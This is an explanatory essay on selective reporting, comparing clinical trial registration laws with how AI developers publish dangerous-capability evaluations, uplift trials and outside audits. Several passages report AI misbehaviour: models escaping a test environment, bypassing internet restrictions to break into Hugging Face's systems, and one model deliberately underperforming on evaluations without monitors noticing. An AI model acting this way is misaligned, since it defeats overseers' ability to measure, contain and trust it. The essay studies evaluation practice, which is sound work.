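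Registration may have helped get null results published. Turner and colleagues give a registry number for eight of the 15 newer trials that were not positive. All eight appeared in a journal, six as clear null results and two in the combined desvenlafaxine paper. Only one of the seven trials without a registry number appeared in a journal. The unregistered trials tended to be older, though, so the difference may instead reflect a change in publishing habits over time.

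Other explanations are possible. The newer trials were typically three times as large, which may have made their null results easier to publish. Companies had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden antidepressant trials. With only four drugs, a few companies' policies could account for most of the change. The remaining 0.05 inflation of the newer drugs' effects disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses the FDA had unambiguously approved, because the companies had reported those results more fully.

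Graded wording is very unlikely to have got the missing trials published. The companies had a commercial reason to withhold them, whether the results were called "not significant" or "little or no evidence". The full results became known because the FDA had demanded them for a different purpose and later made its reviews public.

### Laws that require results

In 2007 Congress extended this idea beyond trials submitted for a drug's approval. The FDA Amendments Act requires sponsors to register many trials of drugs and medical devices on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and to post their results there. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of its primary completion date, when the data for the main outcome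 are complete. Sponsors enter the results directly, so a null result becomes public even if no journal publishes it.

*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists phase I drug trials, observational studies and tests of behavioural treatments among the studies the law does not cover. Most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2024 were not legally required to post results.

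*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors registered 64% of the trials that predated the law's requirements and posted results for 10%. They registered all 41 trials that the law covered and posted results for every one.

Journal publication seems to have improved as well. Before the law, 12 of the 29 trials that were not positive appeared in journals without a misleading interpretation, compared with five of six afterwards. With so few trials, this is only weak evidence of a change (P is about 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). Turner and colleagues also point out that the study included only "pivotal" trials, a label that trials often receive after their results are known, so the sample may have missed the trials most likely to go unpublished.

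Posting results in a registry also lets readers check journal articles against them. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) reports at least one discrepancy between the registry and the article for 74% of the phase III trials examined from leading journals, though some of the discrepancies may be minor.

### What happens when nobody enforces the rule

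Trial registration spread quickly after a committee of leading medical editors announced in 2004 that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. Turner and colleagues recount that registrations rose by 73% within five months the following year. But many journals that officially support the policy still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

Similarly, in economics, the American Economic Association's journals required authors to register field experiments from January 2018. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) found, in an earlier version of their paper, that only 35% of the test results in those journals came from pre-registered articles. Authors did not necessarily break the rule, because it did not require them to register in advance, and some articles had probably been submitted before 2018. But a requirement that authors can meet after seeing their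 results does little to prevent selective reporting.

Where the law does not require results, many sponsors don't post them. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 completed trials that lacked results on the registry in October 2020. Only four fell under the US law as the researchers applied it. The other 1,464 made up about 90% of all the trials that were due to report results. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals. A US court ruling that year extended the law to older trials, so the universities may have broken it in more than four cases.

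Even in the United States, the duty existed for years before the FDA could readily enforce it. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* explains that a rule issued in 2016 allowed the agency to fine sponsors. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines, and Turner and colleagues attributed its failure to do so to a lack of political will.

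Sponsors seem to do better when the FDA has asked for a particular study. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that companies had completed the follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten of the approved drugs examined and had published most of the results. Such studies differ from ordinary trials in several ways, but the FDA knows which company owes each one.

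The FDA still publishes no running count of who has complied with the wider law. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs from the University of Oxford, tracks overdue trials instead. The agency does pursue individual sponsors. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the agency sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 for failing to report trial results.

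## What do AI developers publish from dangerous-capability evaluations, and who decides?

The AI developer usually chooses the dangerous-capability tests, runs most of them, judges what the results mean and decides what goes into the model report. Developers publish a good deal, including findings that make their own products look dangerous, but readers can't tell how much of the testing they are seeing. Outsiders can notice a missing drug trial because its sponsor had to register it before the results came in, but nobody keeps a comparable public list of dangerous-capability evaluations.

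### From a test to a model report

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer tasks, and only vetted users get direct access to it. Anthropic also had snapshots from earlier in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. According to the *System Card* (2026) for both configurations, Anthropic chose whether to test Fable or Mythos depending on the context, and noted its choice with the results.

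Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside evaluators also tested various versions of the model, and Anthropic considered their findings when it assessed the risks and decided to launch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contributed tests relevant to whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic disclosed no such outside assessment of whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

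Anthropic then judged the results against its policy's two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. No single score could determine the result, and the judgment depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts who had worked with the model.

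Another result in the same card shows how much room there is for judgement. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version could run a covert influence campaign against simulated people. The score fell within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and the targets were not real people. Both reasons are sensible, but the second would apply equally to a low score, and readers can't know whether Anthropic would have set a low score aside too. At least the company published the result, so others can disagree with its reading.

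The procedure seems much the same for the successors, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR again contributed a capabilities report, which Mowshowitz covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the new system card.

Developers also write the rules they follow. Most large ones have a safety framework, a document that describes how the company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

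These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. But laws in California and the European Union now refer to the frameworks, and an outsider who reads a framework often can't predict what the company will decide or check afterwards whether it did what it promised.

### What audits of the reports found

STREAM, the proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria. They cover, for example, the number of questions in a test, the safeguards that were active, the scores of human experts and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies while writing it. If a detail could help someone build a weapon, they suggest that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute,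 and include that body's statement in the report.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025 that predate it: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were among the most detailed reports of their time. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then met to settle their differences. The researchers also invited the companies to object.

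Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report. No report met the other seven. The reports gave no example questions and no full account of how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, and they did not state what concrete findings would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

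Some of the missing details change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, an apparent null result. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to separate two strong models. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned readers with a note on its choice of version.

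Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. One set of experts had taken a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model. Readers of the original chart could see that the new model was better than the old ones, but not that it was about as good as a specialist.

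An even larger gap is the lack of an argument that the scores show safety. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet reliably get someone through the hardest stages of making such a weapon. OpenAI placed its models just short of its own high-risk threshold, although o3 had matched or beaten experts on most of the biology tests in the report. Both companies may well have been right, since answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one, and a novice with excellent instructions can still ruin an experiment. But neither company stated which scores would have changed its conclusion. If no score would have, passing the tests adds little support to the claim of safety, as Mayo argues about significance tests.

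A developer that runs or scores a test with a weak method can also get a reassuring score from a capable model without hiding anything. Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, giving the model a single attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. The second figure is closer to real use, because someone using the model for research could usually try several times and keep the best answer. On another set of research tasks, METR got a score of 0.51 from a Claude model that scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, although Anthropic cautioned that the two figures were not directly comparable.

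Anthropic has since explained more of its reasoning, at least about new biological and chemical weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the new model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying for CB-2. Readers can examine that argument and get some idea of what would change the company's mind, namely a model without those weaknesses.

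Readers also need to know who did the testing and on what terms. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 in *Audit Cards*, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on how fully it covered nine kinds of information. Reports did fairly well on what they had tested (1.25 on average) and how (1.15). They did worst on the evaluators' access to the model and other resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three reports gave any information about selection or payment, and none gave much. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, which could include conflicts of interest.

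Quality also varied within companies. Four documents from Google DeepMind had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model and the report from the French developer Mistral each averaged 0.22. Evaluators earn these points by being open about their process, so one who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, could get full marks for that item.

Neither standard would reveal selective publication. STREAM has no criterion for listing every test a developer ran, and the audit card covers only the evaluation being reported. A company could document each published test perfectly and leave out one that went badly.

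### Results that never reach a report

A result can be missing for several reasons, which leave different traces. Most have a rough counterpart among the drug trials.

| What the developer did | What outsiders can see | Similar case in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Never ran the test | Nothing | A trial that nobody began |
| Ran it and left it out | Nothing | The vilazodone trials that no journal published, if the FDA had kept no records |
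| Mentioned it without giving results | That the test took place | A registered trial with no posted results |
| Reported it only with safeguards on | A score that may hide the model's ability | An article that replaces the planned analysis with a more favourable one |
| Ran it on an internal model | Usually nothing | A phase I trial, which US law does not require sponsors to post |

Outsiders can't tell whether a company never ran a test or ran it and left out the result. As of mid-2026, there seemed to be no published trial of whether AI helps experienced biologists at the laboratory bench, although experts may be the first people a model could dangerously help. Such a trial is slow and expensive, so perhaps nobody had run one. Reed and colleagues also note that in spring 2025 some companies had published no report for their flagship models, so outsiders couldn't tell which tests had been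 run on them.

There is some evidence of unreported testing on ordinary benchmarks, which measure general ability. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies sometimes tried several variants of a model on the same benchmark and tuned them to it. Those companies wanted high scores, but McCaslin and colleagues worry that similar practices could spread to safety tests, where a company might prefer a low score.

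Meta is the clearest case of a company that mentioned a test without giving results. In 2025 it said it had tested its Llama 4 models for their ability to help with biological attacks and cyberattacks, but it did not publish the findings. Amazon did much the same for its Nova models, which it tested less. The omission is more serious for Llama 4 because anyone can download the models and remove their safeguards, and Meta can't recall them. Readers can only guess from Meta's decision to release the models whether the tests were reassuring, alarming or too small to tell.

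Testing with safeguards on can also produce a misleading score. Suppose a model would answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions correctly, but its safeguards make it refuse 60% of them. It will score 32%. That score measures how the product behaves today, but not what a person could get from the model after bypassing the safeguards. Publishing scores with and without safeguards would give readers both measures. Anthropic names the configuration it tested, so readers can at least tell which of the two a result measures.

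The largest gap in what developers publish probably concerns models they use only internally. Developers normally publish a model report when they release a model, so there is no obvious point at which they would publish one for a model they keep in-house. Such a model can still do harm. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate parts of their own research. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

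Tying reports to releases can also leave out some of the worst results, even if every report is honest. If a developer builds ten models and shelves two because of alarming test results, the public will see eight reports, each concluding that the risk was acceptable. It will see no reports on the two models from which outsiders might have learned the most.

Outside testing has often had the same limitation. Charnock and colleagues point out that a planned public release usually triggers it, so a model meant only for internal use may never be tested by outsiders. There are exceptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, and refers to one model only as "Model 2". METR has also begun to assess whole companies instead of single models. In its *Progress Report March* (2026), which covers work up to June, METR argues that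 repeating such an assessment periodically is much more promising for some risks than waiting for each public release.

### Why the incentive differs from a journal's

Academics often can't publish a null result, but a developer can use one from an uplift study to argue for releasing its product. If people with the model do no better than people with an internet search, the company can report that it found no significant uplift, whereas a clear effect might mean months of work on safeguards. Developers could therefore have the opposite bias from journals, publishing reassuring null results and holding back alarming effects.

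The reversal also changes how large a study the sponsor might want. Suppose a model really doubles the share of novices who can complete a laboratory task, from 20% to 40%. By the usual normal approximation, a study with 20 people in each group would get a significant result only about 29% of the time. With about 80 people in each group, the figure would be 80%. Hoping for a significant result gives an academic a reason to pay for the larger study, which a developer hoping for a null result lacks. Studies may also be small for innocent reasons, because experts are hard to recruit and a developer may have only a few weeks before a launch. A developer hoping for a null result could also look for an analysis that makes an effect disappear, which is the opposite of P-hacking.

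A developer is less tempted to run a weak test when it must rule out a capability before relaxing its precautions. A small, inconclusive study can't rule anything out, and the remaining uncertainty counts against the model. OpenAI applied this kind of rule to an upcoming model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. It had come to that conclusion only the night before.

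OpenAI made this announcement before it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and left the details of its testing for the system card at launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reported that it had strengthened its protections in response.

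The same overview includes the unflattering finding that Astra could do badly on purpose in an evaluation, when testers told it to, without OpenAI's monitors noticing. A model that held back would produce a false null, so the finding casts some doubt on reassuring results in general. OpenAI stresses that the model did this under instruction and was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall.

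Anthropic has published unwelcome results too. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that the model had broken out of a test environment to read files elsewhere. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two biology uplift trials, and biologists with access to the model did significantly better than those with only the internet. Developers have also published null results, such as the one from OpenAI's 2024 biology study.

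One reason may be that dangerous abilities are often valuable, so a company that withheld its most alarming cyber scores would also be withholding some of its best advertising. When Anthropic launched the previous Mythos model in June, it advertised "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world" in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI's launch post for Astra, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, likewise lists cybersecurity among the areas where the model leads.

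Any commercial incentive to publish alarming results probably varies by subject. A bank will pay for a model that finds holes in its software so it can fix them before an attacker gets in. No legitimate customer wants help with nerve agents, although drug companies value related skills in chemistry and biology. If sales influence what gets published, alarming results should be more common in reports on cyberattacks than in reports on chemical weapons, even if the test results are equally alarming in both. Nobody can check this without knowing which tests the developers ran.

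Published results alone don't show what share of a developer's tests were alarming. Suppose a model report describes eight tests, six reassuring and two alarming. The developer may have run only those eight, in which case 25% were alarming. If it ran 14 and left out six alarming results, the true share is 57%. If it left out six reassuring ones instead, the share is 14%. The report would be the same in all three cases. In a journal, a surplus of P-values just below 0.05 can be a sign of selection, but model reports contain far fewer results, and many of them have no P-value. The filter on shelved models would tend to skew published results towards reassurance, while the value of cyber skills would tend to skew some the other way, and the overall direction of the selection is unknown.

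### What outside evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator can reduce this uncertainty only if it is free to report what it finds. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a standard non-disclosure agreement. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about the results. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and METR did not change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts that relied on information that had become public. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

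A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information, but none of them had the right to approve the report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. The difference between the two projects suggests that an evaluator's freedom depends on what it can negotiate each time, even with the same company.

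The companies still had a good deal of control. Each could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Each company could also leave the project silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its confidential information. The report names four participants, and readers would not know if a fifth had left because it disliked what METR was finding.

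Silent exit is a form of selective publication because a company can see how the work is going before it decides whether to appear. A drug company would have much the same option if it could withdraw a trial from the registry after seeing the data. METR accepted silent exit to get the companies to take part in a first attempt.

OpenAI had wide powers of redaction in another project that summer, an investigation of the Hugging Face hack by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the parties agreed in advance on a description of the project's scope and terms, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Readers can't inspect the redacted material, but the published account, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning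 and collaboration* (2026), opens with the investigators' statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

Such statements are an improvement on the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, which rarely disclosed the evaluators' terms, but they work only if the evaluator is willing to object. METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it writes that this affected both the design of the Frontier Risk Report and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. An editor might cut such claims from any report, but the companies they would have embarrassed also controlled METR's future access.

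Companies can influence the record even earlier, by deciding when to invite an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that controls when reviews happen may be more willing to commission one when it expects a favourable result. The published reviews could then make the industry look safer than it is, even if each one were accurate and complete.

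## Would graded wording change how AI evaluation results are reported?

Graded wording would affect very few of the results AI developers report, because it requires a P-value and most dangerous-capability evaluations don't produce one. Experiments with human participants do produce P-values, but the label then depends on which test the researchers choose, and readers can't tell from it whether the model could be dangerous. They can judge that better by comparing an interval estimate with a danger threshold, provided someone sets the threshold before seeing the results.

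### How often AI evaluations produce a P-value

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists seven evaluations related to chemical and biological weapons. Most produce a score that Anthropic compares with a benchmark. On virology questions that include images, for example, the model scored 0.574 against a benchmark of 0.221, the experts' average. Three of the seven evaluations involved people working with the model, but only one of those had a control group, and Anthropic's discussion of it gives no P-value.

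A statistician could calculate a P-value for an AI evaluation score too. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 on a long virology task where the benchmark was 0.80. If the score came from 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get 81 or more right about 46% of the time. There would then be "little or no evidence" that Mythos Preview exceeds the benchmark. Anthropic more cautiously counted the benchmark as passed. It also reported the highest score from several versions of the model. That makes sense in a safety test, but it would invalidate an ordinary P-value, because the calculation assumes that nobody picked the result for being high.

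Some of the most important judgements don't depend on a score. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on all of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so those tasks could no longer show that it fell short of a dangerous level. Anthropic still concluded, mainly based on what staff saw while using the model, that it was not close to replacing its researchers. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

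Later reports use similar graded wording, but the words don't correspond to bands of P-values. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks, and that its slightly lower election-integrity results were "within the margin of error". OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability had reached the "Critical" level. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

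Graded wording could apply most directly to uplift studies, which are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, whose study had groups of 8 to 10 people. It omitted a larger trial that OpenAI had run on GPT-4 eighteen months earlier, probably because it considered only recent models.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

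In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students each attempted five research tasks related to biological threats. In each group, 25 people chosen at random could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The biologists given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Experts scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4.

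GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

OpenAI reached that verdict after a Bonferroni correction, which limits false alarms by dividing the significance cut-off by the number of tests. OpenAI had five outcomes, five tasks and two kinds of participant, which makes 50 comparisons. Dividing by 50 would lower the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.001 and keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, although OpenAI's description of the method doesn't give the number it divided by. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and therefore made no correction.

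The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was a mistake. In his view, it is meant for researchers who search through many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had an obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He called the result the opposite of P-hacking because he thought an unnecessary correction had hidden an effect, though probably not on purpose.

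Marcus is right that a single planned test needs no correction. But this applies only if OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its main outcome before seeing the data, and OpenAI does not mention a pre-registration. Otherwise, a critic could single out total accuracy simply because it was significant. A dated public plan would have shown whether a correction was needed.

Marcus also noted that more biologists reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and that five coin flips would all come up heads only once in 32 tries. The coin-flip comparison overstates the evidence because the same 50 people did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few more capable biologists than the other group, they could have put it ahead on all five tasks.

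His objection to the sample size is stronger. Groups of 25 can't show that a model gives no dangerous help, and OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) added that the scoring could hide useful knowledge. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later ones, so someone who knew nearly everything could score about as low as someone who knew nothing.

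### Which P-value gets the label?

Graded wording would not have resolved the dispute between OpenAI and Marcus, because the label would still depend on whether the P-value was corrected for multiple tests. If one of 50 tests gives P = 0.004, the result is "strong evidence" on the graded scale. A Bonferroni correction can be made by multiplying the P-value by 50, which gives P = 0.2. That is not significant, and its label is "little or no evidence". OpenAI's footnote gives no P-value for total accuracy, so the uncorrected label could be "moderate", "strong" or "very strong".

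The choice of test also affects the P-value. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a reason for greater concern and counted how many people reached it on each task. Marcus pointed out that on one task, 4 of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would put at least four of the five successes in the GPT-4 group, gives P = 0.17. The two-sided version gives 0.35. A normal approximation, which is less reliable with so few successes, gives a one-sided P-value of 0.08.

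A fourfold difference could therefore count as "weak evidence" or "little or no evidence", depending on the test. A rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 33, so GPT-4 might have halved the success rate or multiplied it by as much as 33. Marcus chose this task after seeing the results, which is another reason not to rely on the difference. The difference deserved a larger follow-up study, but readers could not learn that from either label.

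Claiming "at most a mild uplift" requires an upper limit on the uplift, which a P-value doesn't give. If the footnote refers to the biologists' gain of 0.88 points, the standard error can't have been more than about 0.52, or the uncorrected result would not have been significant. At that maximum, the 95% interval would extend to about 1.9 points. OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be meaningful, so it had little basis for calling this range mild.

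### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

OpenAI questioned whether ordinary significance tests suit evaluations of dangerous abilities. It wrote that many statistical methods are designed to prevent false alarms, but that in these evaluations, missing a danger could be much more harmful than raising a false alarm.

Suppose developers test 100 harmless models and 100 dangerous ones, and each dangerous model raises people's accuracy by half a standard deviation. A false alarm does one unit of harm, perhaps a few weeks' delay, and a missed danger does 20. The table shows how much this difference in harm matters, using one-sided tests and assuming normally distributed errors.

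| People per group | Cut-off for P | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 91 | About 1,810 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 5 | 45 | About 910 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 20 | 18 | About 370 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 3 | About 60 |

With 25 people per group, the Bonferroni cut-off for 50 tests misses 91 of the 100 dangerous models. Raising the cut-off to 0.2 prevents far more harm than it causes here, though it would be hard to defend in a drug trial. A larger study is better still, but every participant in OpenAI's experiment learned something about biological threats, so OpenAI limited their number.

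The graded scale doesn't account for the relative harm of missed dangers and false alarms. A P-value of 0.15 could justify extra safeguards if a missed danger is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, yet its label would be "little or no evidence". A company could change the cut-offs for safety tests, but then the words would no longer mean the same thing as in other research.

### Novices in a laboratory

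Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, avoided much of the problem of multiple tests by registering one main outcome in advance. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core laboratory tasks.

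Four people succeeded with AI, compared with five without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a one-sided P-value of 0.76. On the graded scale, this is "little or no evidence" that AI helped.

Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, told general readers in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the difference was not statistically significant and that the result gave "some confidence there was not a large effect". Whether it does depends on what counts as large. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, slightly more than a doubling. The interval for the ratio includes a doubling, so the trial did not rule one out. But so few people succeeded that the interval for the difference, by a standard approximation, runs only from about −10 to +7 percentage points,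 which rules out the 22-point rise the trial was designed to detect.

Because successes were rare, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, using a Bayesian model that they chose after the experiment. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1, which would mean that AI helps.

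In simple cases with no strong prior opinion, an 85.5% probability that AI helps corresponds to a one-sided P-value of about 0.145. "AI probably helps" and "there is little or no evidence that AI helps" could therefore describe much the same data. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, there is also about a 13% chance that AI more than doubles success on a typical task. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should act on any probability of danger above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If doubling were the danger threshold, a 13% chance would be enough to act on.

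In one task, growing human cells, the evidence label changed depending on which participants were counted. About 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it, and P was 0.059, or "weak evidence". Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, P was 0.025, or "moderate evidence". Both tests were one-sided. Two-sided tests would give P-values of roughly 0.1 and 0.05, at the edges of those two bands. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks because they reasoned that each measured a different skill. With a Bonferroni correction, neither result would have been significant.

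The trial provides little evidence about current models. AI has improved a great deal since August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A more experienced group might also have benefited more from the same models.

### A significant result below the benchmark

In the expert trial in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan related to a virus. Twelve used the model and six had only the internet. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible critical errors, any one of which would make it fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if plans written with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 such errors.

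People with the model did "significantly better" than those without it. If Anthropic ran an ordinary two-sided t-test, a significant difference between groups of 12 and 6 must have been at least about one standard deviation, so the model probably helped a good deal. But no plan was complete, and the plans averaged 4.3 errors. Even the best had two, more than the benchmark's limit of 1.8, so bad luck in a small sample is unlikely to explain why they missed it.

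It is unclear whether "significantly" has its statistical meaning here. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic uses the same word for a model that could "significantly help" someone make a weapon, where it means "a lot". Graded wording could be most useful to a developer in cases like this. Writing "moderate evidence (P = 0.03)", if that were the result, would tell readers the P-value and show that the wording came from a statistical test.

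Anthropic's second expert trial gave ten biologists access to the model and asked each for a plan for a catastrophic attack. The benchmark was at least one plan that both owed a great deal to the model and could credibly work, and nobody produced one. The trial had no control group, so a P-value for uplift would make no sense. An interval is still useful, because zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), which means the trial was too small to show that such plans would be rare.

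### Comparing the three ways to report a result

The table compares a significance verdict, a graded label and an interval. For results expressed as ratios, it uses a doubling of the success rate as the danger threshold. This threshold is only illustrative, because a doubling from a very low rate might not matter, while a smaller rise from a high rate might.

| Result | Significant? | Graded label | Comparison with a threshold |
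|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biologists' total accuracy | Not after correction | Depends on the correction | Gain could be as high as about 1.9 points, with no agreed threshold |
| OpenAI: biologists scoring 8 or more on one task | No | Little or no evidence | Ratio of 0.5 to 33, so doubling is possible |
| Hong and colleagues: three core tasks | No | Little or no evidence | Ratio of 0.24 to 2.62, so doubling is possible |
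| Hong and colleagues: typical task | No test | None | Ratio of 0.74 to 2.62, so doubling is possible |
| Anthropic: biologists' written plans | Yes, if "significantly" is technical | At least moderate evidence, on the same condition | Average of 4.3 critical errors, well short of the benchmark |

Graded labels add little to the significance verdicts in these cases, and both can mislead. Anthropic's result would get the strongest label of the last four, but it is the only one that clearly fell short of its threshold. The two results labelled "little or no evidence" do not rule out a doubling. As with the bandage trials, a much larger study could rule one out and still get the same label.

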